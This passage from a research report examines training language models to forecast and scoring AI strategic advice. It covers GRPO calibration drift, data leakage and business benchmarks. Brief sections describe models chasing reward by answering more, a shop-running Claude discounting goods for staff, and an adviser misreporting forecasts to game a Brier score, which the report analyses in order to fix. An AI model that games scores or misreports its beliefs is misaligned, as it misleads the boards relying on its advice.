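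Systems differ in what they record after a question resolves. *ForecastCompass* (2026) compares its own design with several others. One design has the model write a comment on its earlier reasoning, the probabilities it gave and the outcome. Another stores the whole case and retrieves similar ones later, and a third extracts individual facts. All of them follow a weekly schedule in which only resolved questions can add to the memory, and the model can use that memory only on later questions.

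There is less evidence for memory than for the other kinds of revision. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a forecasting model a notebook to carry from one date to the next, and the model forecast slightly worse than the same system without one. They suspect this was because training never rewarded a note for helping a later forecast. But the notebook held information about questions that were still open, so the result is only weak evidence about whether recording lessons from past errors would help.

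A company's managers can read the notes, delete bad ones and pass the rest to next year's model. But a note can rest on a single case. If a local partner goes bankrupt, the system may record that local partners are unreliable, even though the original forecast of a 70% chance of success was reasonable. Platt scaling, by contrast, requires a set of outcomes before it can adjust forecasts.

### Retraining on yesterday's forecasts

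*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the whole loop every day. It collects candidate events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. Another language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe to publish or impossible to resolve objectively. About 2,000 questions remain each day, and the system selects 500 of them, balancing the subjects and avoiding near-duplicates.

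At 20:00 the model receives questions whose answers should be available the next day. It must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. It makes four separate attempts at each question, and the system stores every search, result and final probability.

At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes. Each attempt's reward is then the negative of its Brier score, −(p − y)², so a perfect forecast earns 0 and a completely wrong one earns −1. An attempt that ends without a valid probability also earns −1.

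The update uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the rewards of attempts at the same question, so nobody has to judge whether the reasoning was good. Suppose the four attempts on the Dallas question gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, and the temperature fell outside the range. Their rewards would be −0.04, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.36, with an average of about −0.16. The 20% attempt is furthest above the average, so training makes the searches and reasoning that led to it more likely, while making those behind the 60% attempt, which is well below average, less likely.

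Han and colleagues ran this for eight days on three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They saved a copy of each model after every day's training and later tested all the copies on the same 500 questions on the same day, so that easier news on some days couldn't be mistaken for progress. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved over the eight days, and most subjects showed gains.

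Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled check, so the system left them out of training. Some sources published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. At that rate, eight days at 500 questions a day would yield roughly 2,600 usable outcomes. If late outcomes differ from timely ones, the model also learns from a skewed sample. This matters for strategy because a delayed product launch is often in trouble, and the problem grows when outcomes take years.

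The models could also read prediction-market websites while they searched, so some of the improvement may come from learning to find and copy the market's odds. That skill does not help a board when no prediction market covers its decision.

### Retraining on the recent past

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training a model on past events it doesn't know about. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on prediction-market questions and news headlines until it matched or beat much larger ones. Combining seven runs gave a Brier score of 0.190.

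Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, extended the idea to questions that a language model writes from the news. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions with the logarithmic score as reward, then tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. Its Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.218 to 0.104.

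Two comparisons in *Future-as-Label* suggest that the training taught the model something that extra computing could not easily replace. Asking the untrained model seven times and taking the middle answer scored 0.239, hardly better than asking once. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. However, the untrained model was a very weak starting point, since its probabilities were little better than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

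Mantic trained a stronger open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions. It graded forecasts with a version of the logarithmic score that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Mantic's own research agents had collected background material for each question in advance. Without that material and Mantic's forecasting tools, the model gained only about 3 points from training and still scored below the 38.6 it had achieved with them before training. This suggests that a company may gain more from gathering better information than from retraining.

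Ye and colleagues built AlphaBet, a system that learns to collect its own material. It revisits each question on several dates before the outcome, searches the news available on that date and gives a probability for every possible answer. Each forecast is scored against the eventual outcome, so 1,028 events yielded 3,965 training tasks. On 230 new events, AlphaBet scored 0.626 against 0.731 for the untrained model, where lower is better. On a second set of questions, it scored 0.528 against 0.612. These scores look worse than the others because many questions have several possible answers and the scale runs from 0 to 2, according to *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which describes the training environment. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers scored 0.771 on the first set and 0.680 on the second.

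In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to do its own searches, using 2,113 questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, at about 5% of the cost. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. Afifi and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those that the market put between 10% and 90%, but the market itself still scored 0.189.

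| Test | Before retraining | After | A trivial forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label*, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.25 (always 50%) |
| Comparison of five scoring rules, 965 news questions, best result | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.204 (always 27%, the frequency in the training data) |
| AlphaBet, 230 events, scale of 0 to 2 | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 (equal shares) |
| *Do Your Own Research*, 265 Polymarket questions | left 21% unanswered | 0.254 | 0.25 (always 50%) |
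| Mantic, points, higher is better | 38.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 (always 18.8%) |

Training a model on more outcomes does not guarantee better forecasts. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions generated from daily news lowered performance, but that the same material became useful after careful selection. Training on a badly worded question rewards the model for guessing what the question's writer meant.

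### How much of the gain is calibration?

If retraining only taught models to use the probability scale better, a company could save money by applying Platt scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities without retraining it. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) call for a direct comparison of the two methods with the same data, model and computing budget. No one has yet run that comparison, so the evidence on whether retraining does more than Platt scaling is indirect.

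In the experiment with five scoring rules, training a model on the Brier score improved its calibration much more than its discrimination. Its calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057. Given an event that happened and one that didn't, the untrained model gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72% of the time, and the trained model did so 75% of the time.

Ye and colleagues tested separately how well their model found evidence and how well it judged that evidence. They gave the articles found by each version of their model to several models to read. Articles found by the trained version improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

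They also asked both versions to forecast without any articles. The untrained model scored 0.801, which is worse than spreading the probability evenly, and the trained one scored 0.765. The untrained model was evidently making confident forecasts without grounds, and training taught it, among other things, to stop. Platt scaling might have corrected some of this overconfidence, but it could not have improved the choice of articles, which accounted for the smaller share of the gain.

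Training also changed how the model in *Do Your Own Research* behaved. Its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, and it answered nearly every question, while the untrained version had answered 79%. A forecast of 50% received a reward of at least 0.75 and not answering received 0.55, so some of this change came from the model learning that answering brought a higher reward.

### Why a proper score can still train a model badly

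Training may not preserve a proper scoring rule's incentive for honesty, because the update depends on how the algorithm processes the scores. The original GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division stabilises training on mathematics problems, where answers are right or wrong, but it distorts training on probabilities.

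Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and the model forecasts it twice, at 0.7 and 0.9. The expected Brier score is 0.21 for the 0.7 forecast and 0.25 for the 0.9 forecast, so training should favour 0.7.

| | Forecast of 0.7 | Forecast of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the event happens | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| After subtracting the average | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| After dividing by the spread | −1 | +1 |
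| Reward if it does not happen | −0.49 | −0.81 |
| After subtracting the average | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| After dividing by the spread | +1 | −1 |
| Expected push, subtraction only | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Expected push, with division | −0.4 | +0.4 |

With subtraction alone, the 0.9 forecast gains a little 70% of the time and loses four times as much 30% of the time, so on average training moves away from it. Division makes every gain and loss the same size, so only which forecast came closer matters. The 0.9 forecast comes closer 70% of the time, so training moves towards it even though it is the worse forecast.

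Larger groups have the same problem in a less extreme form. Ye and colleagues show that division acts as if each outcome's true probability were divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome. With half the attempts at 0.7 and half at 0.9, the spread is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. The chance that training aims for is then

(0.7/0.04) / (0.7/0.04 + 0.3/0.16) ≈ 0.90.

As the attempts rise towards 0.9, the gap between the two spreads widens and the target rises again. For events with a true chance below 50%, the same process moves the attempts towards zero.

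Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this drift in a simple experiment. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true probability, and had a minimal model answer with a whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With division, training drove the answers to 1% for every category below 50% and to 99% for every category above it. The calibration error was 0.239 with division and 0.002 without it.

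The result held for a real language model and real data. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B on laboratory results to predict whether switching off a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without it. The share of predictions on the correct side of 50% was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so checking only whether the model's best guess was right would not have revealed the problem. AlphaBet's developers found the same pattern with both the Brier and the logarithmic score.

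This damage could be serious for a board. A 70% chance and a 99% chance of breaking even both count as "yes", but a company that would not survive a failed entry should treat them very differently.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as Mantic, AlphaBet's developers and both 2026 papers by Turtel and colleagues did. Bereket and Leskovec also got good calibration from two older algorithms. One compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts, and the other trains a second model to predict the reward. Training in the comparison of five scoring rules also left out a common penalty for moving away from the original model, because the penalty would trade forecast quality for similarity to the model that training was meant to improve.

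Mantic also found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score. It suggests that this is because the Brier penalty has a maximum, which limits how much one surprising outcome can change the model.

Even with the right algorithm, a model can learn little from a single outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that similar events are rare and their outcomes partly random. A model can also earn a good reward on a yes-or-no question with poor reasoning, which is much harder in mathematics. They propose extra rewards and subquestions that would test the reasoning more directly. Training on thousands of questions averages out some of this luck, but a company with a dozen past acquisitions has too few outcomes for that.

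### Keeping the answer away from the model

A test on past events doesn't measure forecasting ability if the model has access to the outcomes. Lee and colleagues describe how such leakage undermined several claims from 2024 that language models forecast about as well as the best humans. Some studies asked about events that had resolved before the model's training data ended, so the answers could have been in that data. In others, the web search returned articles written after the event. Some studies also drew large conclusions from small samples.

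Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes both kinds of leakage, because nobody has published the answers. FutureWorld does this, but it has to wait for the outcomes. Studies that use past events need several precautions. *Future-as-Label* used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, wrote each question from earlier articles and excluded any article without a clear date. All its test questions came later than its training questions.

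Live web search is harder to control, since old pages get updated and search engines favour recent ones. AlphaBet instead searches a stored collection of date-stamped news. *Do Your Own Research* allows web searches but passes the results through three filters. The first blocks prediction-market sites, the second removes material dated after the cutoff, and the third uses a language model to judge whether each remaining page reveals the outcome.

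Filters also remove legitimate evidence. One question in that study was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a cutoff of 11 June. Claude Opus 4.5 found a relevant Wikipedia article, but the filter rejected it because it contained a date of 18 June. The model then gave a probability of 35%, while the market probability was 11%, and no meeting took place. A forecaster on 11 June could have read that day's version of the article, so a strict filter can make a model look worse than it would be in use.

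Training data can also leak test outcomes. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but it tested the model on a tournament from the second quarter of 2025. Background material for the later training questions could have mentioned how the tournament's events turned out. The test questions were new to the model, and nothing indicates that a leak explains the gain. Still, training only on events from before the tournament would have ruled it out.

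Companies face the same difficulty when they test a model on their own history. If the press covered the result of a 2019 acquisition, a question about it tests the model's memory as well as its judgement.

### Where the best systems stand

ForecastBench, a public benchmark, tests models and people on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. Lee and colleagues report its results from summer 2024, when superforecasters scored 0.096, the median forecast of the general public scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models they cite, scored 0.122 (lower is better). At the time, a good model roughly matched the public's median forecast and did clearly worse than superforecasters, but those models are now long out of date.

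More recent tournament results are better. Mantic entered the Metaculus Cup, a major competition for amateur and professional forecasters, in summer 2025. That autumn its system beat most of the professionals and the community prediction, which combines the participants' forecasts. The system used off-the-shelf models without retraining, and Mantic's own research agents. This is Mantic's own account, although Metaculus ran the competition. In March 2026 Mantic described the top AI systems as approaching the accuracy of superforecasters on geopolitics and current affairs, and newer models may be more accurate still.

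Betting markets remain harder to beat. In AlphaBet's tests on events from March to May 2026, the market gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times the probability AlphaBet did, on a geometric average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model with the same tools, did only slightly better than AlphaBet. However, the models could read only a limited collection of news, while traders could use anything they found. In *Do Your Own Research*, models that could see the market price scored between 0.186 and 0.215, against 0.189 for the price itself, so none reliably improved on it. Removing the models' access to the price worsened their scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the effect of training.

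These results mostly cover public events with clear answers. In *Do Your Own Research*, 40% of the training questions were about politics and 34% were about cryptocurrency and finance. Every question had attracted at least $5,000 in trades, and few strategic decisions attract that much trading. The forecasts are also unconditional, so good scores don't show that a model can compare a company's options.

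The time spans are also short. FutureWorld's training questions resolved the next day, those in *Future-as-Label* within days or weeks, and those in *Do Your Own Research* and the comparison of scoring rules within 90 days. Training may help more with distant events. Learning from several dates per question improved AlphaBet's score by 0.072 on forecasts made more than two weeks before resolution, but by only 0.017 on those made in the last three days. A board that wants to know whether a new market will break even in three years needs a forecast about twelve times as far ahead as 90 days.

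## How well do models judge strategy when results are the test?

In one of the strongest tests against real outcomes, several language models were better than experienced managers and investors at predicting which new ventures would attract the most money. Models have been less reliable at running a simulated company, where some newer ones did worse than their predecessors. There is little evidence on whether AI advice makes real businesses more profitable. None of these tests covers a decision like entering a foreign market, where the company has to devise its own options and wait years for the result.

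### Ranking ventures before the results are in

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes a forecasting tournament on 30 American technology projects that were still collecting pledges on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to help bring new products to market. The models couldn't have seen the results, because every project had launched after their training data ended and the researchers publicly recorded all the predictions before the results came in.

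GPT-5 condensed each project's page into about 500 words, leaving out names, pledges so far and any mention of Kickstarter. Nineteen models then compared the 30 projects two at a time and predicted which would raise more. Each model judged all 435 pairs twice, with the order swapped the second time in case it favoured whichever project came first. Each project's wins across a model's 870 comparisons determined its rank from 1 to 30 for that model.

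The human judges worked from the same summaries. The researchers recruited 346 managers online, had each judge three pairs, and combined their answers into one ranking. Three current or recent MBA students with professional experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting sorted all 30 summaries on paper. They worked on camera, without AI or the internet.

The main measure was the rank correlation between the predicted order and the actual one:

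ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual place. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.74, and the best of the three investors scored 0.45. With 30 projects, these scores mean Gemini was typically off by about 6 places and the investor by about 9, while a random ranking would be off by about 12.

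The gap between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 5% threshold. Gemini's lead over the managers' combined ranking, which scored 0.19, is much clearer (p = 0.001). Comparing the best of nineteen models with the best of three people also favors the models, since a larger group is more likely to include a lucky high score. But the average model still scored higher than the best investor, at about 0.51.

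The paper compares the models with people and with chance, but not with a simple rule. One such rule can be tested on its list of projects, of which 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. Ranking every physical product above all the software gets 192 of the 221 mixed pairs (one physical product and one software project) right, or 87%. With a coin toss for the remaining pairs, the rule gets about 69% right overall, roughly the same as the best investor. The rule was chosen with the results already known, but it also gets 83% of the mixed pairs right in a second set of 26 projects. A good part of the skill in this tournament may therefore be knowing that people who fund such campaigns prefer physical products to software.

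| Ranking | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Physical products first | 0.63 | 69% | 42% |

The last column gives the money raised by each ranking's top five picks as a share of the money raised by the five most successful projects. The simple rule does badly here, so the best models were evidently doing more than choosing by category. But the scores depend heavily on whether a ranking's top five includes two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner. Together they raised about $911,000, or 78% of the total for the five most successful projects. A ranking with both in its top five scores at least 78% and one that misses either scores at most 66%, which is how the managers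 could do excellently on one measure and close to chance on another.

The researchers repeated the test on the second set of projects, with models only. Correlations were lower, partly because more of the projects raised almost nothing and were hard to tell apart. The models' rankings in the two tests were only moderately correlated, at 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro and most GPT-5 models stayed near the top, but a company couldn't use these results to choose between them.

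The average of Gemini's ranking and the best investor's scored 0.67, better than the investor alone but worse than Gemini alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which human reviewers make a good model's judgements worse. That warning applies to people who see the same 500 words as the model, whereas a manager who has met the founders has information that the model lacks.

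The amount pledged also doesn't measure profit, since a project can raise half a million dollars and lose it all in manufacturing. Campaigns last only weeks, which leaves rivals little time to respond. The forecasters didn't have to carry out the plans they favoured or think of better ones. All 30 projects went ahead, so the researchers learned how every option turned out, which a board choosing between markets never does.

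### Running a battery company for eight years

Strategy also involves a series of decisions that affect one another. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, about 80% of the company's revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from a newer technology, the supercapacitor.

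Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a limited research budget between the old battery and supercapacitors. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery. Supercapacitors earn little until several years of focused research push them past a technical threshold, after which sales can grow quickly. Players who ignore supercapacitors can make good profits for a while but end up with a shrinking company. Those who spend too much on them too early run out of money. The best results usually come from modest early research funded by the old battery business.

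In the main version of the simulation, the player also loses the job if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any one year or stay more than 20% short for over three years, or if the division loses money three years running.

Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit (P), total revenue (R) and final-year revenue from supercapacitors (E):

score = (P + R + E) / 3.

They rescaled each measure so that the worst run scored 0 and the best scored 1. They left the final year's supercapacitor revenue out of R to avoid counting it twice.

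The models could have learned how to win the simulation during training, because teaching materials for it are online. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched those materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its technologies and its customers, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six gave useful advice when asked about the simulation under its new name.

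OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average of 249 MBA students on their first attempt. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the students despite being among the best at ranking Kickstarter projects, so being good at judging other people's ventures evidently doesn't guarantee being good at running one. The even newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 also scored below the students.

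The students provide only a rough comparison. They played at home, and some may have used AI despite instructions not to. They were also taking a course on innovation, which probably led them to expect the new technology to matter.

The weaker recent models mostly made the mistake of protecting the old battery and neglecting the new one. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all supercapacitor research because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". These models earned high profits but achieved little growth, and they were often dismissed early. Telling them to pursue the new technology helped only slightly. The same instruction made o3-mini and similar models overspend on it, and they were dismissed much sooner.

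Some of these results depend on the rules of the game. When Allen and McDonald changed the game so that models could not be fired, o3-mini ranked lower, because its advantage had come largely from cautious pricing that kept it in the job. The newer GPT-5.2 came first in that version. Other recent models still made good profits and neglected the new technology.

The scoring also gives growth roughly twice as much weight as profit, because two of the three measures reward growth and they tended to rise and fall together in the models' runs, with a correlation of 0.76. The standard instructions didn't tell the models which to pursue. An owner who wanted cash from a declining business might have preferred GPT-5 to some of the models that outscored it.

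### What a simulated market can show

A simulation avoids several of the problems that make real strategy hard to score. In Back Bay Battery, the same decisions always lead to the same results, so researchers can replay a year with a different choice to work out whether a loss came from high prices or from neglected research. They can also run hundreds of companies through eight simulated years in the time a real company takes to produce one set of accounts.

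However, the simulation's designers decide which strategies succeed. Clayton Christensen, who helped create Back Bay Battery, was known for the theory that successful companies fail because they neglect disruptive technologies. In the simulation, a company that ignores supercapacitors declines. Many real technologies never live up to their promise, so a model can lose points for caution that might save a real company money.

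A high score therefore shows that a model can find a good strategy in this market from limited information, but not that it can tell whether a real company is in such a market. Testing that would require many simulated markets, including some where the new technology fails, and briefings that don't make it obvious which kind of market the model is in. Allen and McDonald propose a similar test for future benchmarks, with automatically generated scenarios whose market structure changes.

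Other tests have given models a small business to manage. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. The better models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that collapsed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule. Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. Those models are now old, and the tasks tested daily management more than strategy, but the results do show that good judgement about individual decisions isn't enough if the manager can't keep track of the business.

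### Advice that people acted on

In much of the research on AI and strategy, experts rate advice without waiting for results. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten business plans from applicants to a European start-up programme and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each. Investors were at least as interested in the AI's plans as in those of entrepreneurs the programme had accepted. In a separate test, the model's ratings of business plans correlated at 0.52 with those of experienced investors. But investors and models may share prejudices, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

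Experts can give higher ratings to advice that is more often wrong. Allen and McDonald describe an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On one business case, those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, but their written recommendations got higher marks for quality. A board that judges an adviser by its reports could make the same mistake.

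*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial that measured business results. The researchers randomly gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Over five months, the AI adviser made no difference to revenue and profit on average. Owners who were doing well before the trial gained roughly 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those who were doing badly lost roughly 8 to 10%.

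The researchers suggest that struggling owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the size of these effects is out of date. The difference between the two groups matters more for scoring, because it means results depend on the client as well as the adviser. If strong companies consult one model and weak companies consult another, comparing the companies' profits is a poor way to tell which model gives better advice.

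In the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues, the strategy scholar Teppo Felin cites a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools. The adopters became better at picking companies that resembled past successes, but less likely than other investors to back the unusual ventures that occasionally became huge. That can hurt a venture fund, because a few big winners often produce most of its return. However, the adopters chose to use the tools, so they may have differed from other investors in other ways, and the tools weren't necessarily chatbots.

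Language models may also prefer the familiar. A 2026 study in Harvard Business Review found that they favour fashionable strategies whatever the company's circumstances. The study measured the consistency of the advice, not its results, so the fashionable strategies could still have been good ones. But a model that gives every company the same recommendation shows no discrimination, like a forecaster who gives every market entry a 30% chance.

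### Can strategy give AI something to learn from?

Felipe Csaszar wants benchmarks to give AI as clear a signal in strategy as a chess program gets from winning or losing. His paper on the Kickstarter tournament goes further, claiming that strategy becomes "a self-correcting domain rather than a contest of conviction" once people can elicit a model's judgements, score them against outcomes and revise them.

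The tournament covers the first two of those steps. Neither it nor the battery study involved training a model on the results, so neither tests whether models would learn strategy from a benchmark. In the battery study, recent models improved on science questions but got worse at managing the company. This suggests why Csaszar wants a benchmark, since general progress in AI may not be enough to improve strategic judgement.

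Csaszar also expects computing power to make up for imperfect judgement. Chess programs combine a rough evaluation of each position with a search through enormous numbers of moves, and he thinks AI could search millions of business ideas in the same way. But a rough evaluator makes more mistakes as the search grows. Suppose 1,000 of a million plans are excellent, and a model approves 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It would approve 800 excellent plans and 199,800 others. A chess program can check a promising move by playing on under known rules, but a company would need a reliable simulation of its market to check a plan this way.

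Felin sees a deeper problem than a lack of benchmarks. In his view, a good strategy starts from a new theory of cause and effect that is specific to one company and that most people don't yet believe. AI learns from what has happened across many companies, so it can only identify what usually works. For example, past records might show that most companies need a local partner to enter a market, but they can't show that a particular company doesn't need one if its plan relies on something nobody has tried. Felin adds that a model trained on everything written by 1633 would have classed Galileo's claim that the Earth moves round the Sun as false.

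*Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in the same journal issue, bases a similar argument on how language models work. They learn to predict the next word, which makes common patterns in their training text more likely than rare ones. The article concludes that current models can't make strategic breakthroughs but are useful for much of the other work that strategy involves. The argument explains why a model might lean towards conventional advice, but it doesn't establish how strongly, because a new plan can consist entirely of ordinary words and familiar ideas.

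Csaszar replies that people also have only the past to learn from. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, also on the panel, says that most innovation combines existing ideas and that the fair comparison is with fallible human experts. In one study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about half of the cavities.

The Kickstarter results count against Felin's strongest claim, that language models can offer nothing useful about the future beyond a summary of what people have written about it. The projects were new, and the best models ranked them well and identified the two biggest successes. But both successes were consumer gadgets, a familiar kind of product on Kickstarter, and the simple rule about gadgets and apps shows how much a general pattern can predict. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results don't refute Felin, since standardised descriptions and quick consumer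 decisions may suit pattern-based prediction.

Felin's claim about inventing strategies remains untested, because both experiments supplied the options. The Kickstarter founders had already devised their products, and the battery company could only adjust prices, forecasts and research spending. In a fair test, models and people would propose their own plans, and researchers would carry out some from each group and compare the results, which would cost far more than ranking 30 summaries.

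He also cites research by Gius, which found that start-ups that divide expert judges are more likely to succeed, and argues that averaging opinions hides this. Researchers could easily test this claim with the tournament's existing data, which include rankings from nineteen models and the money each project raised. They could check whether the projects on which the models disagreed most raised more than their average rank predicted.

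Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist on the panel, takes a position between the two. She thinks AI could learn to make routine choices, such as how to run a marketing campaign, because companies have many past examples with known results. For major decisions that depend on innovation, she says it is unclear what the correct answers in the training data would look like.

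## How can advice be scored when only the chosen option is tried?

If a company waits instead of entering a market, nobody can directly score its adviser's forecast about entering. Scoring only the forecast for the chosen option can even reward the adviser for steering the company towards a worse option. Choosing at random some of the time removes that incentive, but few boards would do this for a decision they can't reverse. They can use a different scoring formula, along with indirect evidence about the options they turned down.

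### Why a poor selector can look good

In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked in *Psychological Review* how people come to trust their own judgement and why they keep trusting it when it is poor. Part of the answer is selective feedback. A personnel manager, for example, never sees how rejected candidates would have performed. If most applicants would have done well, even a manager who chooses carelessly sees mostly successes.

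Suppose a company could enter 100 markets, 70 of which would be profitable, and an adviser picks 20 of the 100 at random. About 14 of the 20 will succeed, and that 70% success rate looks like skill. But the adviser's selection added nothing, because about 56 of the 80 rejected markets, also 70%, would have been profitable too. The company can't learn this from its own accounts, because they contain no results for the markets it rejected. An adviser that always says "wait" looks even better, because the company never enters a market and fails.

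### How a score can reward bad advice

When only the chosen option is scored, an adviser can also improve its score by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose the adviser believes that option A has a 60% chance of success and option B a 5% chance. The company takes the option the adviser rates more likely to succeed, then computes the Brier score for that option alone.

| | Honest report | False report |
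|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 60% | 1% |
| Forecast for B | 5% | 5% |
| Option the company takes | A | B |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Company's chance of success | 60% | 5% |

The false report cuts the adviser's expected penalty by four-fifths and nearly guarantees that the company fails. Nobody checks the 1% forecast for A, because the company never tries A. The adviser forecasts B honestly, so over many such decisions the options it put at 5% would succeed about 5% of the time, and it would also look perfectly calibrated.

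The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it guarantees an incentive for honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect which event gets scored. Here, the adviser's forecasts influence which option the company tries, and only that option is scored. An honest forecast of q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at either extreme, so the adviser scores best if the company takes the most predictable option. When every option is more likely to fail than to succeed, that is the option most likely to fail.

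Paying advisers only for improving on an earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a scheme, called a decision market, in 1999. A company runs a separate prediction market for each option and uses the final forecasts to choose. It then cancels the markets for the options it didn't take and pays traders in the remaining market according to how much they improved the forecast.

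Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example in which a trader can score higher by lying. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but has good reason to put solar at only one-third. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the option she considers worse, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with first noticing the problem, in 2010, for a single expert.

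### Choosing at random

The known repair has two parts. The company gives every option some chance of being the one it takes, and it divides the score by that chance. Write r for the chance that the company takes a given option, p for the adviser's forecast of success and q for its true belief. If the company takes the option, the penalty is (p − y)²/r. Otherwise the option adds nothing to the adviser's score. Its expected contribution is therefore

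r × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] / r = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The r cancels out, so adding up the options gives the same expected penalty as if the company had tried all of them and scored every forecast. The adviser can still influence which option the company is likely to take, but this no longer improves the adviser's expected score. It does best by setting p equal to q for every option.

In the example above, suppose the company takes the higher-rated option 95% of the time and the lower-rated one 5%. The honest adviser's expected penalty is now 0.24 for A plus 0.0475 for B, or 0.2875. For the adviser that puts A at 1%, it is 0.5881 for A plus 0.0475 for B, or 0.6356, so lying more than doubles the expected penalty.

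Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't mark. If every question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that are less likely to be marked, students have a reason to work on all of them.

They also prove that a decision market needs the randomness. If two traders disagree only about an option the company will never take, any given report earns them both the same expected payment, so no payment formula can give each of them a reason to report what they really believe about that option.

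Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that the adviser doesn't need to know each option's exact chance of being chosen, as long as it trusts that every option has some chance. They also adapt the method to markets in which people trade contracts. If the company had only a 5% chance of taking an option, a contract that would normally pay $1 if that option succeeds pays $20 instead.

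### What the randomness costs

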